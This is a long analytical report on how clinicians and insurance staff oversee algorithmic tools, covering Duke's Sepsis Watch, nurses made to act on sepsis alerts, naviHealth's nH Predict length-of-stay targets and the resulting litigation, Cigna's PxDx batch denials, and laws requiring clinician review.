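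Some critics doubt that doctors should be making these decisions at all. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that when AI consistently outperforms humans, it also outperforms humans and AI working together, so a doctor's oversight could make care worse. Advisory Board (2026) reports that the essay predicts autonomous AI will be ready for some, perhaps many, medical tasks by 2030. Two of its four authors are Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, and Neal Khosla, who heads a health company. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians disagree and want AI only to assist doctors.

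The essay's argument applies only to tasks at which AI is consistently better, so a hospital needs to find out which tasks those are. The outcome tracking that Patil and her colleagues recommend would help if it recorded both what the AI advised and what the doctor did. For example, if patients at a dialysis clinic did worse whenever doctors changed the recommended dose, the clinic would have good reason to ask its doctors to override the AI less often.

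## Sepsis Watch: nurses who had to bring an AI's warning to doctors

In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using an AI system called Sepsis Watch. When it flagged a patient in the emergency department, the alert went to a nurse in another part of the hospital, who had to telephone the patient's doctor. The dialysis software, by contrast, sent its advice straight to the prescribing doctor. The nurse and doctor had seldom worked together before, and the doctor had the higher rank. The nurses got the system working, partly with methods they devised themselves, but at least some of them would not argue with a doctor who disagreed.

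### A deadly disease with no single test

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's own tissues and can make organs fail within hours. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) cites government figures of about 1.5 million cases and 250,000 deaths a year in the United States. Without treatment, the death rate can exceed 30 percent, according to *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*. Once a doctor recognizes sepsis, treatment is usually straightforward and starts with antibiotics.

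Recognizing sepsis early is much harder. Blood cultures, which can reveal an infection, take a day or more, and specialists who review the same cases often disagree about which patients have sepsis. One clinician told Elish that the diagnosis often comes down to "gut instinct".

Since 2015 Medicare has required American hospitals to report how often they complete a set of tests and treatments for sepsis within three and six hours. Duke did poorly on this measure. Its clinicians thought that staff usually noticed sepsis but failed to follow up. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), the developers' own account of Sepsis Watch, describes an earlier attempt to use automatic warnings. A pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff canceled 86 percent of the notifications.

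### From health record to phone call

Sepsis Watch reads patients' electronic records. Every five minutes, fixed rules check whether anyone in the emergency department already meets the hospital's criteria for sepsis. Every hour, a neural network estimates each patient's risk of meeting them within the next four hours. Patients who meet the criteria appear on a tablet as black cards, and those with a risk score above 60 percent appear as red ones. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports a daily average of about 14 black cards and seven red ones, in a department with about 200 visits a day.

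The tablet belonged to a rapid response nurse, a critical care specialist who attends to patients in trouble anywhere in the hospital. The nurse had to phone the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, about every black or red card. If the physician agreed that the patient needed sepsis treatment, the nurse moved the card to a treatment list and made sure the antibiotics and tests followed on time. If not, the nurse moved it to a list of patients who needed no treatment. The nurse could not diagnose or treat sepsis, or move a card to either list without calling first.

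Only about one in five flags at the 60 percent threshold was right, so a score above 60 percent did not mean that the patient had a 60 percent chance of developing sepsis. On an average day, then, five or six of the seven red cards were probably false alarms, and the nurse had to call a busy doctor about each of them.

The model also took account of what doctors had already done, such as giving antibiotics. One physician quoted in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) said that a call came an hour after every blood culture the physician ordered. Such an alert partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion of infection, so a doctor who agrees with it is not simply deferring to the machine. The call could still be useful, because the same physician admitted considering infection in these cases without being worried enough to start the full treatment.

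### The usual order reversed

For the research institute Data & Society, Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the introduction of Sepsis Watch and found that it upset the normal relationship between doctors and nurses. Doctors usually make diagnoses, and nurses carry out the treatment that follows. With Sepsis Watch, a nurse phoned a doctor with something close to a diagnosis for a patient the nurse had never seen. In *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of their report, Royer (2020) says that this caused tension at first and that emergency physicians complained about losing some of their professional discretion.

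The physicians also had practical objections. Each call interrupted their work, often without telling them anything new. Some asked the nurses whether the program had to do with lawsuits, because they feared being sued if they declined to treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis. Mock-juror studies suggest this fear is reasonable. Others thought that senior doctors at a large teaching hospital were the wrong audience because they already think about sepsis constantly, and that trainees or smaller hospitals would benefit more.

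The eight nurses Sandhu interviewed had a median of ten years in nursing, and one had 30. The seven physicians had a median of five years as attending physicians, not counting their training, and one had only nine months. But the nurses' experience did not give them the final say. "I don't try to argue with them. They are the physician," one nurse said. Another thought that telling a doctor to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well" because the emergency staff didn't know the rapid response nurses.

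The nurses had reasons besides rank for holding back. The one who refused to argue pointed out that the doctor knew the patient, while the nurse was looking at a computer screen. Someone equal in rank to the doctor might sensibly have given way too, if they had seen only the screen. The second nurse thought it would have been easier to press a point when working side by side in the emergency department, which suggests that distance and unfamiliarity mattered as well as hierarchy.

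### What the nurses added

The nurses soon found ways to make the calls more welcome. They grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call and avoided phoning just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time to talk.

Many of them also read the notes, test results and medical history in the patient's chart before calling. In a sample call that one nurse gave Sandhu, the nurse says that the patient has come up as high risk, mentions the cough that brought him to the hospital and the antibiotics he has already had, and asks, "Are you thinking sepsis?" The details show the doctor that the nurse has looked into the case, and the question leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. It is also easy to answer with a no, much like the "Descend?" that the Tupolev's copilot used to challenge his senior colleague.

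The designers had expected the nurse to see the card and call the doctor. Instead, nurses read the chart first, which was the closest thing to an independent check before the call. Sendak and colleagues report that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot but adjusted with experience.

Checking could delay the warning, though. Nurses who felt uncomfortable calling about a patient with little information in the record often waited for more to arrive. Before the launch, half of the patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department met the criteria within about two hours of arriving, so waiting an hour could use up much of the early warning the model was supposed to provide. Sometimes the delay occurred because the physician was resuscitating someone and could not come to the phone.

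Data & Society calls what the nurses did "repair work," which it describes as often hidden and undervalued. The hospital's weekly reports, for example, included the number of patients on each list, how long cards waited and how many treatment steps staff completed on time, but left out the chart reviews and the handling of the calls. A manager who read only these reports could have credited the software with results that depended on a nurse's tact.

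The developers came to recognize some of it. They credited the nurses in their publications. When they saw nurses keeping notes on a paper form, they added more room for comments in the app. They also stopped requiring nurses to call a doctor who had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment.

### Trust without an explanation

Duke's developers left the decision with the physician partly because they did not think a risk score should settle it. Experts had no agreed definition of sepsis, and the developers meant physicians to weigh the score against an examination of the patient. The team also worked with regulatory officials to make sure Sepsis Watch counted as decision support and not a diagnostic medical device.

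Before the launch, physicians told Elish that many colleagues saw AI as a threat to their autonomy. The team also wanted to win doctors over, so it called Sepsis Watch a "tool" and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in presentations or messages to staff. This probably made the launch smoother, but it can't have helped doctors understand what they were being asked to trust. The nurses and physicians told Sandhu that they lacked the knowledge to judge the model's validity.

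The model's scores came without explanations, and the team made little effort to add any. Treatment for sepsis is largely the same whatever the cause, so a doctor can begin without knowing it. Doctors also rely every day on laboratory tests without being able to explain how they work. One researcher told Elish that the human body is a black box too. The hospital's clinical leaders preferred a more accurate model to one that was easier to interpret.

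The team tried to earn trust by showing that the model worked at Duke. The team ran Sepsis Watch silently for three months, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. At staff meetings, the developers presented patients whom the model had flagged hours before a doctor diagnosed sepsis, along with some of the model's failures. They also wrote a one-page list of uses and warnings, similar to a drug label, and discussed switching the system off if care did not improve.

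This is a reasonable way to decide whether a hospital should use a model, but it doesn't help a doctor much with an individual patient. Physicians still asked the nurse why the model had rated someone who didn't look septic as high risk, and the nurse didn't know. The nurse could offer facts from the chart, but these may not have been what raised the score. A plausible reason could therefore help a doctor spot sepsis or make a false alarm more convincing. The comparison with laboratory tests is also imperfect, because regulators check that those tests are reliable, while regulation of hospital AI was only beginning.

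### Who trusted it, and how much the interviews can show

The nurses thought more highly of the model than the physicians did. They said it was clearly better than the scoring system they had used before. Physicians complained of false alarms, and one recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch.

The two groups had different experiences of the program, so professional culture, with nurses accepting the machine and doctors guarding their territory, may not fully explain their different responses. The nurses were trained in person, received data on the program's success, and sometimes later met flagged patients on their own unit who had turned out to have sepsis. The physicians heard about the program in meetings and emails, did not see the app, and mostly experienced it as an interruption. Several of them asked for feedback on cases they had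 missed and the model had caught, which suggests that better information might have narrowed the gap.

The evidence comes from a small number of people at one hospital. Elish's research over the project's two and a half years included 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators and more than 30 hours of observation. Sandhu's 15 interviews, held between January and April 2019, averaged 35 minutes. Department leaders invited the participants, and four of the 15 had helped develop the program, so the sample may lean toward people who liked it. Elish had independent funding but co-wrote the developers' 2019 paper.

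Fieldwork like this is good for uncovering things nobody planned to measure, such as the chart reviews, but it cannot show how often nurses kept quiet when they thought a doctor was wrong, or how often the doctor was in fact wrong. The hospital could have estimated how often physicians agreed to treat by comparing the number of cards with the number of patients moved to the treatment list, but neither of the developers' papers gives such an estimate.

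### Did patients do better?

Duke was pleased with the results and soon extended Sepsis Watch to all three of its emergency departments. A leader of the pilot says in the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch* that, in Medicare data, the rate of completing the three-hour treatment steps doubled from the average of the previous two years. But the hospital itself counted 1,377 patients from March to August 2018, of whom 50.9 percent had received antibiotics and two key tests within three hours. Doubling that rate would exceed 100 percent, so the Medicare figure must come from a different measure or a different set of patients.

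HIMSS, a health technology association, reports that Duke's sepsis death rate fell by 31 percent. In the earlier group, 122 of the 1,377 patients died, so a reduction of that size would mean about 38 fewer deaths in a similar group. But HIMSS does not say which periods or patients it compared, and it reports the figure on a page promoting its own model for rating hospitals.

Duke also registered a clinical trial, which MedPath lists as complete with 32,003 patients. The developers chose to compare patients before and after the launch, rather than with a control group treated at the same time, because they worried that the small team of trained nurses would apply what they had learned to the control patients too. That is a fair concern, but with this design any other improvement in sepsis care during the same period would look like an effect of the software.

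Better compliance with Medicare's sepsis treatment steps would not prove that fewer patients died, either. A review of 17 observational studies found no robust evidence that the steps reduce deaths, according to epocrates' *Does the CMS sepsis management bundle lower mortality?* (2025).

If Sepsis Watch saved lives, the neural network may not have been the main reason. About two-thirds of the daily cards came from the fixed rules. Elish and Watkins wondered whether the phone calls alone had helped by keeping sepsis on doctors' minds. One physician described becoming more vigilant and half imagining the Sepsis Watch staff watching from upstairs. A hospital could separate these effects by having nurses make the same calls about patients selected using only the fixed rules.

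A study of a different model in two other emergency departments also points to the nurse's role. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after the model's introduction. Nurses said they had notified a doctor in about 55 percent of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. However, the nurses may have notified doctors mainly about patients who were obviously ill and would have been treated quickly anyway.

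### When the alert becomes an order

Other American nurses have the opposite complaint, that they must act on alerts they believe are wrong. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026) describes the experience of Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. A few years earlier, an elderly woman had arrived in his emergency room with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required.

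Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large amount of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without the extra fluid.

This is mainly Hart's account. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its staff. The software may have been right that the patient had sepsis, since people with kidney failure can also have it. Hart objected to the standard treatment, so a protocol that made an exception for dialysis patients might have prevented the dispute, while a more accurate alert would not necessarily have done so.

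Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says it tests its systems rigorously and leaves decisions to the care team. Both accounts can be true, because a nurse may be free to reject an alert but still have to evaluate it first.

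False alarms can't be the whole reason for the resentment. Duke's red cards were wrong about four times in five, a worse record than Mitchell's estimate, yet the nurses there liked the system. Two of them had helped design it, and some enjoyed the detective work, which one preferred to the physical routine of the ward. Mitchell's colleagues, by contrast, have to leave one patient's bedside to check on another. The error rates are not strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that nurses' attitudes depend on what an alert makes them do as well as on how often it is right.

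Nurses' doubts have also proved justified in some cases. In 2023 UC Davis Health gave patients on its bone marrow transplant unit a wearable sensor called BioButton. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, found its alerts vague and said it did not track the early signs of the strokes it was supposed to help detect. The hospital dropped it after about a year because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 227,091 hospital stays and found that the second version of a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic still produced many alerts, few of them correct.

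Beebe's union contract allowed her to demand a formal discussion with management before the sensors arrived. She did so, but felt that managers treated nurses who asked questions as opponents of technology. A right to be consulted also does not protect a nurse who refuses to follow an alert in the middle of a shift, when there is no time for a meeting, as in Hart's case.

These accounts show that such conflicts happen, but they do not show how common they are. Several of the nurses who have spoken publicly hold union positions or testified at union-backed events, and a nurse whose alert caught a real case of sepsis has less reason to contact a reporter. A union's survey of its own members would have a similar weakness, because members are not a random sample of nurses and those with grievances may be more likely to answer. Unions also have aims beyond AI. When 15,000 New York nurses went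 on strike in January 2026, their main demands were safer staffing levels and protection at work, although their union had criticized hospitals for spending on AI while units were understaffed.

### Who may dismiss an alert

At Duke and in Henderson, the alert went first to nurses, but a doctor had the final say. The two cases differed in who had seen the patient and in what would happen if nobody objected.

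| | Duke | Henderson |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted on the alert first | A nurse elsewhere in the hospital | The charge nurse |
| Who had examined the patient | Usually the emergency physician | Hart, the bedside nurse |
| Who settled the matter | The emergency physician | A physician who overheard the argument |
| If nobody objected or intervened | The alert led to no treatment | The patient received fluids |

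Duke left the decision to the physician, who usually knew the most about the patient. But an experienced nurse who had read the chart closely could know more than a physician who was too busy to think about the call. Nurses still had to phone about a red card they were sure was a false alarm, and they could only ask the physician to act, even if they were sure the card was right.

In Henderson, Hart had seen the catheter, while the charge nurse relied on the alert and the protocol. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, notes that models miss much of what staff observe directly, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Bedside nurses are often the first to notice these things. But Hart's colleague treated his objection as a refusal to follow orders, and the plan changed only because someone of higher rank happened to overhear.

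## naviHealth: insurance staff measured by agreement with a prediction

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the health insurer UnitedHealth Group, used software to predict how many days each patient would need in a nursing home. In 2023, managers expected staff to keep their patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted total. Most of the staff were nurses and therapists trained to judge whether a patient could safely go home. UnitedHealth says that the software is only a guide and that doctors make every decision to deny coverage. Even if that is true, the target gave staff a reason not to disagree with the software.

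### Paying for care after the hospital

Americans who qualify for Medicare can get their benefits through a private insurer under Medicare Advantage, and more than 31 million had done so by 2023. That year, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated how these insurers limit post-acute care (nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay). The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints four of their articles.

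Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. Private plans must cover the same services, but they can stop paying once they judge that a patient no longer needs them. The plans have a financial interest in shorter stays, but there are other reasons to keep stays short. For decades nursing homes earned more by keeping patients longer, and some billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Most people would also rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection.

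UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion. The company manages post-acute care for UnitedHealth's own plans and for other insurers, including Humana. Its prediction tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million earlier patients. It then estimates how much therapy the patient will need and when they will be ready for discharge.

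STAT's reporters watched a case manager use the tool for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The case manager answered questions such as how well the man could eat with a spoon, and within minutes the tool estimated a stay of 17 days.

An estimate like this describes how long similar people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. "Length of stay is not some biological variable," Ziad Obermeyer, the Berkeley researcher, told STAT. Some earlier patients left because they could no longer pay, and others had relatives who could look after them. Even an accurate average is too short for patients who recover more slowly than most. If staff try to end each stay on the predicted date, the prediction will look more accurate than it is.

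### From prediction to denial

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of the process. About 2,000 care coordinators, whom STAT calls case managers, work with patients and nursing homes. They use nH Predict to help plan a patient's discharge and choose the date of the next coverage review. At the review, the case manager collects the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case to one of about 122 doctors, known as medical directors. According to the company, only a medical director can deny care, and does so by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict.

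A patient who receives a denial can appeal to an outside contractor that reviews such disputes for Medicare, and eventually to a judge. Meanwhile, the patient has to leave the nursing home, pay for the stay or run up a bill.

A length-of-stay target works against patients, even though the process favors them on paper by requiring a doctor for a denial but letting a nurse or therapist approve an extension alone. Each extra day a case manager approves counts against the target, and a referral that ends in a denial helps to meet it. The doctor reviews the case after the case manager has decided whether to argue for more time and has assembled the evidence.

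The case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder, shows that doctors at naviHealth could also use the prediction. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that she would need 16.6 days in a nursing home, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or use the bathroom without help. Records that STAT obtained show that a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate two days before the denial, in arguing that she no longer qualified. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

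Walter's case shows that at least one medical director used the estimate as a reason to end coverage. UnitedHealth says its doctors don't do this today. Her case doesn't disprove that, because her insurer was a different company, Security Health Plan, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth.

### A 1 percent target

According to internal documents obtained by STAT, each case manager's goal for 2022 was to keep stays within 3 percent of the days nH Predict had projected. For 2023, the goal fell to less than 1 percent. Managers calculated the figure across all of a case manager's patients, so a short stay could offset a long one.

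The allowance was still very small. The case manager STAT's reporters watched had 27 patients. If the tool had predicted 17 days for each, the total would have been 459 days, and 1 percent of that is less than five days. A group representing nursing homes described a patient whose doctors had prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond the 13.2 days the tool predicted. Paying for that patient's full treatment would have taken more than three times the allowance.

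The 2023 target may not have been three times as strict as the 2022 one, though. It counted "short stays", in which patients soon returned to the hospital or chose to go home early, and the 2022 document did not mention these. Including them would make the target easier to meet, and a patient who became sick enough to go back to the hospital would improve the case manager's score.

In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors. The lawsuit, the documents and the former staff support different parts of this account.

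| | Internal documents | Former staff | The lawsuit | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Within 3% of predicted days in 2022, under 1% in 2023 | Supervisors watched the figure closely | The target limited employees' discretion | It was one of several measures and did not apply to individual patients |
| Penalties | Managers tracked staff against the target each month | Missing it could cost people their jobs | The company disciplines and fires staff who deviate | Denies this |
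| Coverage decisions | Staff complained that doctors ended coverage for patients who still needed treatment | Doctors refused most requests for more days | The software replaces doctors' judgment | Doctors make every denial under Medicare's criteria |

The lawsuit is not independent evidence for the first two rows, because the complaint cites STAT's articles for both. The existence of the target is the best-supported claim, since UnitedHealth confirmed it to STAT, though the company disputes how managers used the target. A spokesperson said that when case managers missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at the possible reasons.

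The evidence that staff were punished for missing the target is weaker. STAT's November 2023 article on the target relied on three former employees, two of them anonymous. The third, an occupational therapist named Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her that spring for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. But she had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Her account shows that the target counted against her, but not that missing it alone was enough to get someone fired.

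### The same tool under a new owner

Several former employees told STAT that the tool had helped them understand what a patient was likely to need, and one supported it because it helped people get home sooner. They objected to how the company used it after Optum, UnitedHealth's health services division, took over in 2020. "It was very much about following the algorithms," one former reviewer said. Managers questioned whether employees who repeatedly asked for longer stays needed retraining.

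This is useful evidence about culture because the employer changed while many of the staff and the basic tool stayed the same. The case managers' professional training gave them reasons to override the prediction, and they said they had been freer to do so before the purchase. If they are right, management changed their behavior without changing their profession. But they were looking back on a job that some had left unhappily. naviHealth also hired many more clinicians after the purchase, and rapid growth is an ordinary reason to standardize training.

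In its training materials, Optum told case managers how to respond if a nurse at a nursing home argued that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to say, in part, that nH Predict had compared the patient with similar people around the country, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson said the aim was to get nursing homes to provide evidence. Asking the question could do that, but it also means treating the prediction as correct until somebody proves otherwise.

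In internal messages from 2021, some case managers complained that medical directors had ended coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. When staff asked about one doctor who repeatedly overturned their advice, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." naviHealth told STAT that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its doctors to read every document. If the supervisor was right, this doctor was signing decisions without doing the individual review that the signature was supposed to represent.

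*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) quotes a 2024 Senate investigation report as finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. UnitedHealth's plans started using naviHealth in July 2019. The increase can't be attributed to nH Predict alone, because naviHealth also brought its own staff, training and rules for approving care, and the pandemic began in the same period. The figures also don't show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

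### What the appeals figures mean

The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90 percent of denials are reversed when patients appeal, but that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders do. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the claim about reversals.

If both figures are correct, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800, so the appeals could not show how many of the 100,000 denials were wrong.

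| If, among the 99,800 denials without an appeal | Wrong denials in total | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| None were wrong | 180 | 0.18% |
| Half were wrong | 50,080 | 50.08% |
| All were wrong | 99,980 | 99.98% |

The patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical. People with a strong case, a determined relative or a lawyer are more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and some of them may have the strongest cases.

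Even a review of every denial would not give an error rate for nH Predict. The tool predicts a length of stay, while reviewers on appeal decide whether the patient qualified for coverage on a particular date. Medical directors may deny care for reasons unrelated to the prediction, and a patient's condition may change after the prediction. A review of denials would also leave out patients whose case managers approved more days and patients who went home when predicted without dispute. To measure the tool's accuracy, researchers would need to compare its predictions with how long patients needed care, as judged by clinicians who had not seen the predictions.

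The two percentages also come from different sources. The plaintiffs plead the 90 percent figure "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't claim to know it firsthand. They take the 0.2 percent from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021. Most people in those plans are under 65, and the study covered denials of all kinds.

The appeal rate for nursing home care must be much higher than 0.2 percent. Patients in Medicare Advantage plans filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against the ending of rehabilitation services in 2022, according to STAT. If that were 0.2 percent of these decisions, insurers would have cut off rehabilitation more than 113 million times that year, or over three times for every person enrolled. Still, even if one in ten patients appealed, nobody would know whether the other nine denials were right.

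Shareholders suing UnitedHealth's directors give a still higher figure. Their *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) alleges that members won 99.7 percent of their appeals against denials of post-acute care. If true, that would be a strong reason to audit the denials that nobody appealed, but it would not show how many of those were wrong.

A denial can be wrong even if the patient loses an appeal. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and nH Predict estimated that she would need 15 days in a nursing home. UnitedHealth stopped paying soon afterward, while she could not put weight on the leg and staff were moving her with a mechanical lift. She lost her first two appeals. After nearly three months and a bill of almost $40,000, a judge ruled that her insurer should pay all of it.

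One former case manager told STAT that a supervisor instructed her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the company could start another review. The patient might gain only three or four days before the next denial. naviHealth said repeated denials could have good reasons, such as a family finishing a wheelchair ramp that the patient needed to go home. According to Lynch, managers also tracked appeals by case manager, and her supervisor told her that hers were too high. She took this to mean that she should have prepared her patients better for discharge, though a manager could reasonably have treated frequent appeals as a sign of wrong denials.

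### What the court will decide

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions, and the two claims concern whether the company kept that promise.

This makes the case narrower than much of the public argument about it. The plaintiffs say members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the human review they were promised. A jury could agree without finding that any particular patient needed more care. It could also find that doctors made the decisions, even if many of them were wrong.

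UnitedHealth then argued that case managers' performance targets were irrelevant because case managers cannot deny care. It offered documents to show that it did not pay medical directors according to how many requests they approved or denied. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota did not let the company limit its disclosure to those documents. Her *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to produce performance, pay and disciplinary records for post-acute care coordinators and medical directors going back to November 2017. The company must also produce documents on how it developed nH Predict and how its internal AI board reviewed the tool, but not the source code.

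Those records could answer many of the questions that STAT's sources could not. They should show whether case managers who missed the target lost pay or their jobs more often than others, and whether that changed after the 2020 purchase. Elkins left open whether nH Predict in fact determines coverage.

In September 2026 UnitedHealth again denied the main allegations and added a new defense, that the plaintiffs cannot recover part of a premium that regulators have approved. The plaintiffs had objected that the addition came too late. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) had set a deadline of December 31 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent all affected members, and planned for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) has since given the plaintiffs more time for their expert evidence and asked both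 sides to propose new dates for the later stages, so the trial may be delayed.

### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

naviHealth's critics say that doctors deferred to a prediction. At Cigna, another large insurer, the complaint was that doctors barely looked at the claims at all. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 with a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time.

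PxDx checks whether Cigna will pay for the test or procedure given the diagnosis on the claim. If not, the claim goes to a doctor, who can sign off on a batch of denials at once. The average of 1.2 seconds per claim is hard to reconcile with individual review, because nobody can read a medical record that quickly.

Cigna responded that PxDx only matches codes and does not use AI. It also said the checks cover common, low-cost procedures and take place after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from getting care. The second point does distinguish PxDx from naviHealth, where a denial can force a patient out of a nursing home, although a Cigna patient may still get an unexpected bill.

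Neither point explains what the doctor contributes. If a mismatch between two codes is enough to settle a claim, the insurer could say openly that software denies it and offer an easy way to correct mistakes. A doctor needs time to review the claim if the decision requires medical judgment. The comparison with naviHealth also shows that review time is a limited test of oversight. A medical director there could spend half an hour on a file and still defer to the prediction, particularly if the case manager had already decided not to argue for a longer stay.

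### Rules that require a clinician

The principle of individual review is older than these tools. In *Fox v. Bowen*, a 1987 case about Medicare patients in nursing homes, a judge ruled that each patient was entitled to an assessment of their own circumstances, which the government could not allow blanket rules to replace.

A federal rule that took effect in 2024 applies this principle to software in Medicare Advantage. Insurers must consider the individual patient's circumstances when deciding whether care is necessary. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told STAT that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay but may not end coverage based on "that prediction alone". A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. CMS planned to begin audits in January 2024. It can fine insurers or stop them from enrolling new members,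 but STAT reported that the fines are usually too small to matter and that enrollment bans are rare.

Several states have passed similar laws for the insurance they regulate. Since January 2025, California has barred health plans from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only doctors and other qualified professionals may make those decisions. Arizona, Maryland and Texas passed related laws in 2025. These laws mostly don't apply to Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans, as it overrode most of the claims against UnitedHealth.

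Requiring a clinician is a sensible minimum because it would rule out denials that no qualified person had considered. But naviHealth's process already included a doctor before 2024. Under its internal rules, frontline clinicians could not approve rehabilitation for most permanent nursing home residents and had to send those requests to medical directors, which staff saw as a restriction. Two people with experience of the process said the directors usually refused the requests. The company said the cases were complex enough to need a doctor and disputed that the doctors almost always denied them.

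There is some evidence that practice changed as the federal rule approached. UnitedHealth says its case managers have not used nH Predict when deciding whether to approve care in advance since May 2023, a month after regulators published the rule. On November 8, 2023, managers told frontline staff they could use more of their own judgment on requests they previously had to send to doctors. "You tied our hands so tight," one employee said of the old rules, describing colleagues' surprise at the change. naviHealth attributed the change to an internal review and said it had nothing to do with federal scrutiny. By then senators were investigating the company and STAT had been publishing articles about it for eight months, so the rule was at most one of several pressures.

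UnitedHealth renamed naviHealth as Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, and in February 2026 the company said that case managers still used nH Predict to help schedule reviews of patients already in nursing homes. The federal requirement concerns the grounds for ending coverage, so an insurer could comply with it and still judge its staff by how closely stays matched a prediction. A regulator could check for this by comparing, before and after January 2024, how often case managers approved days beyond the predicted date and how often doctors agreed when case managers asked for more.

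## Judges and child-protection screeners: two public professions given risk scores

naviHealth's managers could check each month how closely an employee kept to a prediction. Judges have no such manager. They learn to value independent discretion, and they can usually reject a risk score's recommendation by giving a brief reason. In Kentucky, Virginia and Pennsylvania, many judges did so or paid the scores little attention. The staff who screen reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, need a supervisor's approval for some overrides, yet they were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong.

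### What a risk score is

After an arrest, an American judge decides the terms on which the defendant can go home to wait for trial. The judge may require money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. By law, bail should be no higher than needed to bring the defendant back to court and protect the public. A pretrial risk score uses the records of earlier defendants to estimate how likely someone is to miss court or be arrested again. A sentencing score estimates the risk that a convicted person will reoffend.

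Some scores come from machine-learning models with hundreds of inputs, but many are simple checklists. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) reproduces the 12 questions Kentucky used from March 2011. A hypothetical defendant might score as follows.

| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Verified local address for the past year? | No | 2 |
| New charge while another case is pending? | Yes | 7 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction? | Yes | 2 |
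| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | Yes | 2 |
| Other eight questions | No risk factor | 0 |
| Total | | 13 |

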